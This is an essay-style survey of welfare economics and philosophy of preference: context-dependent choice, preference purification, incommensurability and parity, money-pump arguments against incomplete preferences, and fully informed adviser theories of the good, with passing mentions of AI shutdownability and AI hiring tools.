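If somebody breaks Omar's mug, no single sum counts as fair compensation. Bernheim and Rangel replace the economist's usual measure of compensation with two figures, which for Omar are $7.12 and $3.12. He is unambiguously better off than he was with the mug if he is paid more than $7.12, and unambiguously worse off if he is paid less than $3.12. If his insurer offers $5, P* doesn't determine whether he would be better or worse off.

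Any ranking that closes this gap must overrule at least one of Omar's choices. If it puts $5 above the mug, he chose badly when he kept the mug as an owner. If it puts the mug above $5, he chose badly when he took the money as a chooser. If it ranks them equally, the mug is better than $4, but as a chooser he would take the $4. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that any relation that never overrules a choice makes only comparisons that P* already makes.

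Adding contexts can only remove comparisons, because x must beat y in every context. For example, showing someone an arbitrary number can change what he will pay or accept. If Omar would ask $10 for the mug after seeing a large number, the gap extends to $10. Bernheim and Rangel concede that counting every conceivable situation might create so many conflicts that choice becomes "essentially useless as a normative guide".

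More encouragingly, they also prove that P* approaches an ordinary complete ranking as the effects of context shrink. If Omar's two prices were $5.00 and $5.10, the gap would hardly matter. The experiments on wording suggest that most moral judgements change fairly little, so P* might preserve much of what people think. Still, a single contrary choice is enough to create a gap, however often the person has chosen the other way.

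P* does not help the cafeteria director choose between cake and fruit. Joe took each when he could have had the other, so neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel show more generally that if a change affects only the context, and not the options, its effect on welfare is always ambiguous by their criterion.

### Which choices to throw out

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard some choices before applying the definition. This leaves fewer choices that can conflict, so P* can rank more pairs. But somebody has to decide which choices to discard. Many of the workers in Amsterdam ordered fruit a week ahead and then took something unhealthy when the snacks arrived. One could trust the early choice because temptation was a week away, or the late one because people appreciate food properly only when it is in front of them. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, we can't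 tell which is right from the pattern of choices.

If we ask the worker which choice she stands by before the snack arrives, she is as far from the chocolate as she was when she ordered the fruit, so her answer can't independently test whether distance improves judgement. Her answer is also a third choice, made in a context of its own. If it counts equally with the other two, it can only add gaps. If it overrules them, she needs a reason to give it that authority, and a further choice about choices would need one too. Bernheim and Rangel see no logical place to stop. Reflection in general has the same problem, because what someone concludes on a quiet evening is also a judgement made in a particular context.

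Going by the majority of a person's choices doesn't work well either. There is no neutral way to count contexts, since one can always divide them more finely, and she may think most clearly in a rare context.

Bernheim and Rangel prefer a narrower standard of error. They would discard a choice if the person was wrong about what her options were because she failed to notice, remember or understand something. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be run over. Evidence other than choices can help identify such cases. If a man picks one option when he hears the descriptions and another when part of the information is in writing, it would help to know whether he was reading in the dark.

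This standard doesn't help with Omar, who knows what a mug is and what $5 is in both contexts. It helps with Joe only if he never noticed the fruit behind the cake. In that case he was in effect choosing from a counter without fruit, and the director can ignore that choice. But if he saw both and found the one in front more tempting, he made no mistake about his options, and the gap remains.

### Purifying preferences

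Sunstein and Thaler have a broader idea of error. They argue that people sometimes choose worse for themselves than they would if they knew all the facts, could think without limit and had perfect self-control. If we leave aside whether complete information is a clear enough idea, the director could try to work out what Joe would choose under those conditions and arrange the counter accordingly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who endorsed a version of this approach in 2012, calls it *preference purification*.

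Purification helps the director only if the purified preference is the same in every context. If Joe still preferred whatever was in front after his errors were corrected, she would still have no single preference to follow. Infante and colleagues argue that economists assume the preference would be the same without defending that assumption. They say the economists treat a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but faults in the shell, such as inattention and weak self-control, stop him acting on them. Psychologists can explain how attention changes people's choices, but they have no comparable theory of how the inner agent would arrive at his preferences.

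A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows how hard it can be to find the mistake. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. If u is the value of $500,000, v is the value of $2.5 million and getting nothing has value 0, the first preference requires u > 0.10v + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10v, but the second requires 0.10v > 0.11u.

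The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a way to purify such answers, for example when a doctor has to decide for an unconscious patient who once filled in a survey. The doctor estimates how far the patient's answers overweight or underweight probabilities, then recalculates with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues question what error this corrects. People who answer Allais's questions have just read the probabilities. If they read that an outcome has a 1 percent chance, they will say so when asked, so they don't have false beliefs about the probabilities, even though they choose as if they did.

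The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility theory, at first had the forbidden preferences himself. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets and saw that, within each pair, the gambles differed only if one of the first eleven tickets came up. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his preference in the second pair and said he had corrected an error. Savage became consistent through reflection, but he did so by trusting his reaction to a new comparison over his reactions to the old ones. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

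### A customer with no flaws

Infante and colleagues test purification directly by imagining a customer called SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Would he choose the same dish wherever it stood on the counter?

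Suppose SuperReasoner accepts that a dish's position is no reason to value it more. He then can't judge the cake better than the fruit when the cake is in front and worse when it is behind. But his reasons may not settle which dish is better overall. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If there is no such formula, SuperReasoner has no overall preference. He still feels drawn to the dish in front, as Joe does, so his choice would depend on how the dishes are arranged, without violating any principle of good reasoning.

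Requiring a fully rational person to have a complete ranking wouldn't help the director learn what Joe prefers. SuperReasoner could meet that requirement by inventing a preference, perhaps for always choosing fruit over cake, but an invented preference isn't one that Joe already has.

The example assumes that SuperReasoner's reasons run out, so it can't show that this happens to any actual customer. It does show that choosing differently in different contexts doesn't prove that someone has made a mistake.

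### Can purification do without an inner agent?

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) finds three objections in the critique: that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policy should help people to choose instead of satisfying purified preferences. He denies that purification needs an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts about the actual Joe are enough to conclude that Joe has a purified preference for fruit. He also suggests experiments that present options without bias.

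In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add detail to Joe's story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that life has a place for spontaneity. When he looks in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money to buy cake, he might have stood at the counter regretting that he had to eat fruit. Asking which context shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when he gives it. Unbiased experiments are hard to design for a similar reason. Choosing between two bets and pricing each one both look like fair ways to elicit a preference, yet they produce the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

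Hausman is surely right about some people. If Joe regretted his binges even when he was hungry and looking at a cake, his judgements would agree across contexts, and the director would have good grounds for putting the fruit in front. But one would have to find out whether he felt that regret.

Hausman also holds that preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone, so satisfying them doesn't in itself make a life go well. Gaps in a person's preferences are then less worrying, because there can be a fact about what is good for her even where her preferences give no evidence of it. Philosophers who think that a person's preferences determine what is good for her can't respond to the gaps this way.

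A more recent defence of purification defines Joe's purified preferences as those of a version of him whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are consistent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. It makes no claim about how a flawless person would reason, and it needs no inner agent because the definition doesn't depend on any process in Joe's head. However, several consistent versions of him may be equally close. Suppose he intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires taking the fruit, but intends to take the cake. He could become consistent by giving up either intention. Ines could likewise become consistent in three ways, each of which ranks a different flat first.

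Defenders of this definition can break ties by appealing to common knowledge about welfare, for example that health is usually good for people. This may be a sensible way to run a cafeteria, but the tie-breaker doesn't come from Joe's preferences, and only people who, like Hausman, treat preferences as evidence of welfare can use it.

Alternatively, true preferences might depend on context, so that Joe truly prefers cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. Purification would then give a definite answer in each context. But Joe would get what he truly preferred whichever dish the director put in front, so his preferences would give her no reason to favour either arrangement.

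Bernheim does without hidden preferences. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, he argues that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties, and he defends defining welfare by choice itself. On this view, choices deserve respect as choices, whether or not they reveal anything else, so there is no need for an inner agent. Infante and colleagues reply that discarding suspect choices is in effect a form of purification. This objection is weak if economists discard only choices like those of the pedestrians, who were not attending to the traffic. It is stronger if they also discard choices made under temptation, because then they have to explain why the tempted person's judgement counts for less.

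So Infante and colleagues go too far if they mean that purification always requires an inner agent. They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as a household paying more than it needs to for exactly the same electricity. But they are right that correcting people's mistakes may not leave one preference that holds in every context, and none of the replies gives a general reason to expect that it will. Hausman now seems to agree with at least part of this. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he criticises Thaler and Sunstein's later book *Nudge* for using purified preferences as its standard of correct choice, which he considers inconsistent with the finding that people have no stable ranking of their options.

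Someone who has to act for another person may still need to fill the gaps. Infante and colleagues compare the doctor whose patient is unconscious to an economist mapping unemployment, who has to assign each job seeker to one address, even those with two homes. The economist chooses somewhat arbitrarily so that the data fit the model. Infante and colleagues call this *regularisation*, and they don't object to a doctor doing the same with a patient's inconsistent answers, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

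## Choosing between two careers: preferences that give no verdict

Joe's preference between cake and fruit changed with the layout of the counter. A person can also have no preference between two options, even when she knows a good deal about both and her frame of mind stays the same. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known example, a choice between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist. Suppose Hanna could succeed at either. She doesn't think either the law career (L) or the music career (M) would be better for her than the other.

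Hanna has no preference between law and music, but she doesn't find them equally good. If she did, a small improvement to one would make her prefer it, as a free breakfast would decide between two equally good hotels. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year (L+). Hanna would be glad of the money, but she would be no closer to preferring law to music.

### The small-improvement argument

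Philosophers have turned this observation into an argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equally good:

1. L is not better than M, and M is not better than L.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.
4. If L and M were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than M, so L+ would be better than M.
5. That contradicts step 3, so L and M are not equally good.

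According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ruth Chang named the argument and defended it against several objections. One objection is that an extra $1,000 makes law a better legal career but not a better career overall. Chang replies in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that a small raise may also fail to make a job in public interest law a better legal career than one in corporate law.

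A sceptic could also say that people are bad at judging such different things, so step 3 may be false. Chang answers with a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a judgement about any particular pair. Law is better than music if the firm pays enough, and worse if it pays little enough. Suppose that one dollar can't turn a law job that is worse than music into one that is better. Then there must be a law job in between, L*, that is neither better nor worse than music. If L* and music were equally good, L* plus 50 cents would be better than music and L* minus 50 cents would be worse. But these two jobs are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption, so L* and music are not equally good.

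This reasoning resembles the old paradox in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald. Chang denies that her argument has the same flaw, but the resemblance is one reason many philosophers suspect that vagueness causes the whole problem.

### Four explanations

Vagueness is one of four explanations of Hanna's position, and they differ about what she could achieve by thinking for longer.

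| Explanation | How law and music compare | What more reflection could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Law is better, worse or equally good, but Hanna doesn't know which | Find the answer |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which of the three is true | Show that the case is borderline, so that she can only draw a line somewhere |
| Incomparability | None of the three is true, and no other comparison holds | Show that her reasons leave the choice open |
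| Parity | None of the three is true, but a fourth kind of comparison holds | Show that her reasons leave the choice open, though a commitment could then make one career better for her |

Ignorance can't explain every case in which preferences give no verdict, though it's a natural first guess for careers, since nobody knows how a career will turn out. Chang asks us to imagine someone who has just tasted coffee and jasmine tea. Neither tastes better to her, and a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. She knows how both taste to her, so it's hard to see what fact she could be missing. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades while one savours the tea, so Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.

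Someone who believes in hidden answers can accept this about tastes but deny it about careers, where people have no special authority. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, Chang (2025) tries to extend the point to careers by imagining a god who can see a person's whole future as a tax accountant and her whole future as a lumberjack. Chang thinks the two futures could be so different that even the god would find neither better, and that a small improvement to one wouldn't change this. Anyone who thinks there is always an answer will reply that the god would know it, so the example is unlikely to change many minds. Hanna can't see her futures in this way, so she should still spend time in a law office and an orchestra before concluding that there is nothing left to find out.

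### Is "better" vague?

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), Broome compares "better" with words like "red". In a row of law jobs that differ only in salary, the best-paid are better than the music career and the worst-paid are worse. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that the jobs in the middle are better than the music career, just as it is neither true nor false that some reddish-orange patches are red.

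He uses a theory of vagueness called *supervaluation*. A vague word can be made precise in various acceptable ways, and a statement containing it is true if it is true under all of them. Suppose that each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking. Some of these rankings put law above music and others put music above law, so it isn't true that law is better or that music is better. But law is better, worse or equally good in every ranking, so it is true that one of the three holds, although no particular one of them is true. Hanna could know every fact about both careers and still not be able to say which is better.

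Broome's main argument in 1997 was against the idea that middling law jobs are definitely not better than music, worse than it or equal to it. Such a group of jobs would surely have blurred edges. Near the upper edge, there would be a job for which it was false that music was better, but not quite false that the job was better. Broome thought this small advantage was enough to make the job better. Similarly, if Canberra has to name a suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye was greater but not false that Exe was, the suburb should be named after Exe. This *collapsing principle* moves every job on the blurred edge into the clearly better group. The edge would then be perfectly sharp, and Broome finds it hard to believe that such an undetectable cut-off exists.

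The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. For holidays, he prefers large countries to countries that aren't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland isn't large, and France is a borderline case. It is therefore false that Ireland is better than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is better. But France is better only if it is large, and it isn't clearly large. In a 2022 chapter of a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts that the principle isn't true in every case, though he thinks it may hold in most ordinary ones.

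The vagueness view doesn't depend on the principle. Elson defends it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that it can explain most of what is puzzling about these choices. The view is also simple, because nearly everyone already agrees that words like "better" are vague.

Chang argues in her draft that hard choices aren't cases of vagueness, because people can resolve vagueness by stipulation and shouldn't resolve hard choices that way. If it's unclear whether an odd vehicle counts as a bus, somebody can decide that it does, but nobody should place a child in foster care by tossing a coin between two precise definitions of the child's best interests. The foster care example is a good reason to take the choice seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the choice isn't a case of vagueness. A parliament that sets the age of criminal responsibility has to draw a line through a vague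 area, and it would also be wrong to do that by tossing a coin.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz thinks it is false, not merely indeterminate, that one career is better than the other or that they are equally good. He thinks Hanna can still choose rationally. She has good reasons to take up either career, so either choice is justified, and her will can settle the choice that her reasons leave open.

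For some goods, Raz thinks that refusing to compare is part of having them. People are usually indignant when offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He doesn't infer that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. In his view, someone willing to trade them has chosen a life that may be fulfilling in many ways but lacks that kind of companionship. If he is right, the lack of a comparison is not a defect in a person's values, and she would lose something by making one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chang's objection that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

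Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She calls the remaining relation *parity*. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a small improvement in either wouldn't change that. She then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this at each step back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

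Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Each step up the series looks harmless, just as removing one hair from a full head does, but many such steps can lead from a truth to a falsehood. Chang had anticipated trouble from vagueness, but Elson thinks her defence deals with only one of the two ways it could arise. If he is right, the example of the sculptors doesn't establish a fourth relation.

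Chang thinks that once Hanna has run out of reasons, she can give herself a new one by committing to music. Or she can drift into music, taking the job for its good points without committing to it.

Chang's draft applies this to the design of AI systems, which she thinks should flag hard cases and leave them to people. Suppose a hiring program finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other a more creative colleague. If the hiring committee commits to productivity, two later candidates who would otherwise have been on a par may no longer be. The verdict on the later pair therefore depends on which candidates the committee happened to see first, and Chang accepts this path dependence as part of how human values develop. She also insists that the committee itself has to make the commitment, and that a program's prediction of it cannot replace it, even if the prediction is correct.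 If the same is true of Hanna, nobody can find out which career is better for her by working out what she would commit to after ideal reflection.

Suppose several well-informed versions of Hanna thought the matter over separately. If she is only missing a fact that reflection can uncover, they should all reach the same answer. Under the other three explanations, they could form different preferences without any of them making a mistake. Wlodek Rabinowicz even defines two options as being on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other.

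### More than one utility function

Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. No single function can represent a gap in someone's preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In 1962, Robert Aumann studied utility theory without the assumption of completeness and showed that a function can still give x a higher number than y whenever the person prefers x to y. But the function also gives numbers to options that she doesn't compare, so one can't infer her preferences from the numbers.

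In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of functions, U:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Their theorem covers preferences between lotteries, where u(x) is the average utility of lottery x, and keeps the other standard assumptions of expected utility theory. Hanna's case needs only two utility functions, which might represent two ways of weighing income against music.

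| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Music (M) | 50 | 50 |
| Law (L) | 60 | 40 |
| Better-paid law (L+) | 61 | 41 |

Both functions put L+ above L, so she prefers L+. They disagree about whether M is above or below the law jobs, so she has no preference between M and either of them. The raise doesn't change this because it is much smaller than the disagreement. Bernheim and Rangel's rule similarly left gaps because it required choices in different contexts to agree.

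Preferences with gaps can still decide some difficult cases. Suppose there is also a slightly better-paid music job, M+, worth 51 on both functions. Hanna can choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives her L+ on heads and M+ on tails. The second gives her M on heads and L on tails. However the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two gambles give her. But the first gamble averages 56 on u₁ and 46 on u₂, and the second averages 55 and 45, so the first is better on both functions. Caspar Hare, who devised this kind of case, also thinks one should take the first gamble, though it is hard to explain why it is better when she wouldn't prefer its result on either heads or tails.

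### Counting the completions

A completion of a person's ranking keeps all their existing comparisons and fills in the missing ones. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every ranking with gaps but no circles has a completion. If the number of options is finite, we can build one by picking any two options that the ranking doesn't compare, putting either one above the other, adding whatever transitivity then requires, and repeating until there are no gaps. This never creates a circle, because putting x above y could do so only if y was already above x, and we only pick pairs that haven't been compared. The theorem also covers infinite sets of options, but nobody may be able to say what the completion is in those cases.

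Hanna's one existing comparison is L+ ≻ L. She can complete it in five ways:

- M ≻ L+ ≻ L
- M ∼ L+ ≻ L
- L+ ≻ M ≻ L
- L+ ≻ M ∼ L
- L+ ≻ L ≻ M

If she adds M+ to the list, and her only other comparison is M+ ≻ M, there are 13 completions, or six without ties. Ines can repair her circle of flats in three ways and then put the houseboat in any of four places, which gives her twelve rankings even if she allows no ties. With ten options and no comparisons, there are more than 3.6 million completions.

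Szpilrajn's method works whichever option is ranked higher at each gap. So a ranking with even one gap has more than one completion, and the only comparisons all the completions share are the original ones. The theorem shows that Hanna could complete her ranking without contradicting herself, but it doesn't show that any particular completion is hers.

Completing her ranking would also change how she treats money. She currently has no exact salary at which a law job stops being worse than music. She would have one if she ranked law jobs at every possible salary and some were better than music and others worse.

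### Pumping money from a circle

Some philosophers and economists argue that Hanna ought to fill the gaps in her preferences anyway, because people with incomplete preferences can end up with less than they could have had. They model this argument on the money pump argument against circular preferences.

Imagine a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She has a ticket to Los Angeles, and she pays a dealer $10 to exchange it for one to San Francisco. She pays another $10 to exchange that ticket for one to New York. Then, since she prefers Los Angeles to New York, she pays a third $10 to get her original ticket back.

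The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this assumes she would pay some sum for each exchange, however much she has already spent. Her preferences between cities don't guarantee that. She might also see what the dealer is doing and refuse to start, although Johan Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have designed a version of the pump to overcome objections to the simple one.

Every exchange was worth the money by her own preferences, but she ends up with the ticket she started with and $30 less. The loss makes the conflict between her preferences obvious, though like Ines, she still has to find a reason to give up one of them.

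### Pumping value from a gap

The argument against gaps in preferences needs only two exchanges. Hanna has the better-paid law job, L+. Somebody offers her the music job, and since she has no preference between them, she takes it. Later she can exchange the music job for the original law job, L, and since she again has no preference, she does. She now has L, which pays less than the L+ she could have kept.

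This is a weaker argument than the one against circles. The traveller wanted every exchange and would pay for it. Hanna just doesn't mind hers, so she won't pay for them and is free to refuse. She can also protect herself by following the rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. By taking the music job, she turned down L+. L is worse than L+, so she refuses it and stays in music. The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that people with incomplete preferences can avoid harm by sticking to their earlier choices in a similar way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended the rule, and Sami Petersen has proved that agents who follow a more general version never have to carry out a plan worse than another they could have chosen.

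In his chapter in the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome returns to Sartre's student to raise a problem for the rule. Suppose that on Monday the student can escape to Britain by a fairly safe route, but he decides to stay with his mother. By Tuesday only a dangerous route is open, and he takes it. The rule forbids this because he has already turned down a safer journey. But he may have realised overnight that his decision was wrong, and Broome thinks it is then permissible for him to go, even at greater risk.

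Broome can still explain what went wrong. Because the safe route is better than the dangerous one, staying can't be both at least as good as the safe route and no better than the dangerous one. So on every precise ranking, either the safe route is better than staying, or staying is better than the dangerous route. One of the two decisions was therefore definitely a mistake, although it may be indeterminate which. This is a point in favour of the vagueness view, because if staying and leaving were simply incomparable, each decision would be permissible and neither would be a mistake. But this explanation doesn't require the student to have a complete ranking.

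Hanna's rule therefore seems too strict as a requirement of rationality. She can still adopt it as a policy, and it protects her from the pump without filling her gaps in advance. But in practice, the rule fills some of them as she makes choices. If she gave up L+ for M, she will refuse to exchange M for L. If she had instead given up M+ for L, she would refuse to exchange L for M. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but she acts as if music were better than law in the first and as if law were better in the second.

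### Committing in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have something to gain by filling them. They were writing about artificial agents, which Thornley hopes will be easier to shut down if their preferences are incomplete, but the argument also works for choosing between careers.

Suppose Hanna is equally likely to start in L or M. She will have one chance to move from L to M, and then one chance to move from M to L+. If she moves only to jobs that she prefers, she never moves, and she ends up in L or M with equal probability. Suppose she instead commits in advance to moving to M if she starts in L, and then to tossing a coin over whether to take L+. She will end up in M or L+ with equal probability. Her chance of a career in music is still one half, but she has replaced L with L+. The average rises from 55 to 55.5 on u₁ and from 45 to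 45.5 on u₂, so she prefers the second policy. To follow it, she has to act as if M were better than L and tied with L+, which is one of the five completions.

Thornley replies that if Hanna knows which offers are coming, she can compare whole plans and pick a better one, while still having no preference between the careers. Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which offers they will get, so they need commitments that work well on average.

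Thornley then shows that commitments don't always help on average either. Suppose Hanna has to choose between L and M without being able to look ahead. Choosing M has a 50 percent chance of later giving her the option of L+, and choosing L has a 50 percent chance of later giving her the option of M+. If she chooses L with probability p, the probability that she misses an improvement on the job she chose is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to one career doesn't reduce it. If the chances were 60 and 40 percent respectively, she could reduce it to 0.4 by always choosing M.

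So Wentworth and Lorell are right that a commitment can help, at least for an agent who has to fix a policy in advance and expects some offers more than others. But if the 60 and 40 percent were reversed, Hanna would do better to commit to law because the job market was different, even though her values were the same.

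## The fully informed adviser: whether idealised preferences are well defined

Hanna's preferences don't decide between law and music, but she has never worked in a law office or played in an orchestra for a living. A version of her who knew what both were like, and who could think more clearly, might prefer one. *Full-information theories* of a person's good treat this version of Hanna as her adviser. On these theories, if the adviser would want music for Hanna, music is better for Hanna because the adviser would want it for her.

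Brandt's version relies on the desires that survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, relies on A+, the perfectly informed version of a person A. We can write either proposal as a function:

I(p, m, o) = ≽

Here p is the person, m is the procedure that improves her, o is the order in which she meets the facts and experiences, and ≽ is the preference relation she ends up with. The function might have no value, if nobody could go through the procedure and end up with preferences. It might have several, if a different order or an equally good procedure would lead the same person to different preferences. It might also have a single value that leaves some pairs of options unranked. If an adviser knew everything about both careers and ranked neither above the other, she could only show Hanna that there was no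 need to look for more facts.

Brandt distinguished desires that would actually weaken under his treatment from desires that might conceivably do so. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this is no distinction, because "would" already refers to a hypothetical situation. That doesn't seem to follow, since there is a fact about whether a glass would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. But we know roughly what dropping a glass involves, and it is much less clear what fully informing a person involves.

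### Lives that one mind can't compare

To compare Hanna's careers, the adviser has to know what each life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument as a series of alternatives. If the adviser doesn't live a life, he may miss something about it, since some experiences give information he can't get any other way. If he lives all the lives in turn and remembers them, the earlier ones change how he experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss: someone who remembers many kisses can't experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone.

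If the adviser instead forgets each life before he starts the next, he experiences every first kiss as a first. But his judgements may then differ depending on which life he has just lived, and somebody has to combine them.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, choosing between lives can change a person's tastes, while choosing between flavours of ice cream doesn't. Someone who chooses whether to be attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is also deciding which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, most people would already have to be a certain sort of person. Rosati argued that an adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that he would have no personality of his own from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that she shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not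 that he is impossible. Even if he existed, he might understand both lives perfectly and still be useless because he had no preference between them.

Don Loeb's objections, also from 1995, are more practical. It could take many lifetimes to learn what the adviser needs to know, and his verdict might change as he learned more. Limiting him to the science of Hanna's day would make her good depend implausibly on when she was born. Gwern answers that a powerful enough mind wouldn't share human limits, and that human psychology is only one of many that physics allows. This deals with the shortage of time, but it makes the adviser less like Hanna, and she may wonder why his preferences should count as hers.

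Gwern's main reply is that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes a mistake, a standard no agent could meet under any moral theory. For instance, computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop, and a moral agent could face a decision that depends on whether a particular program stops. An adviser who is nearly always right should be good enough. But this reply is easier to accept if the adviser only gives evidence about Hanna's good. If his preferences determine her good, there is no separate fact about it for him to get slightly wrong. He could be wrong about what a life is like, but then the theory has to appeal to what he would want without that error, and Sobel doubts that there is any such thing.

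Norlin suggests a more modest adviser who knows everything Hanna is capable of knowing. Somebody could be in that position, so the function would have a value. But she may have no preference between lives she can't fully imagine. And since what Hanna can appreciate depends on what she has already experienced, where she starts may also matter.

Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. An adviser who understands how Hanna's blunt remarks hurt her friends has to empathise with them. If Hanna lacks empathy, she may not care what this adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers a related worry, that full-information theories tie a person too closely to her current motives. It counts the person's ideals about what kind of person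 to be among those motives. Railton's design also helps, because A+ considers what to want in A's position rather than in his own. But Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his new desires aside, and compares this to a measurement that disturbs the thing being measured.

### The same facts in another order

Railton worried in a footnote that A+ might not be definite enough to have a single set of desires. People can often say how a small change in belief would change a desire. If Lonnie learned that milk would make him worse, he would stop wanting to act on his craving for it. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps we can extrapolate step by step from Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus. Railton adds that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if".

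The order of Hanna's experiences could matter even if each one had a predictable effect. Suppose her enthusiasm for music stands at 40, and she would choose music if it were above 35. A month with an orchestra adds 20 points. A month in a law office, which teaches her to value a steady income, halves whatever enthusiasm she has. If she goes to the orchestra first, she rises to 60, falls to 30 and chooses law. If she goes to the law office first, she falls to 20, rises to 40 and chooses music. These numbers are invented, and with others the order would not matter. If the law office took away 15 points instead of halving her enthusiasm, she would finish on 45 either way.

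Railton also suggests that desires follow beliefs. People with very different desires usually have different beliefs too, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If the definition of A+ fixes all his beliefs, it may therefore fix his desires. This suggestion has some merit, because a person who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability reaches the same beliefs from the same evidence in any order. Path dependence in an ideal reasoner would have to come from experiences that change her desires directly, as Hanna's two months do. But the fact that beliefs and desires tend to vary together in ordinary people is weak evidence that beliefs fully determine desires.

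In the same footnote, Railton allows that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing. More than one thing would then be tied as best for A. Disagreement between two versions of A+ is different from a tie. If one improved Hanna prefers law and the other prefers music, raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 won't settle the disagreement, because the second Hanna will still prefer music.

The form of the information may matter as much as the order. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that people may want different things depending on how the same facts are represented. The wording of the disease problem had a similar effect. Hanna could learn about a law firm's working hours from a table or from a tired lawyer's diary. Brandt's requirement that information be vivid doesn't settle which to use, because the diary vividly conveys exhaustion while the table does the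 same for how the hours add up over a year. Giving Hanna both would still leave open which she should see first.

Some choices also change the chooser's preferences. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. A fully informed adviser would know this, but couldn't work out from this alone which of the two later preferences to go by.

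### Why improve the adviser at all

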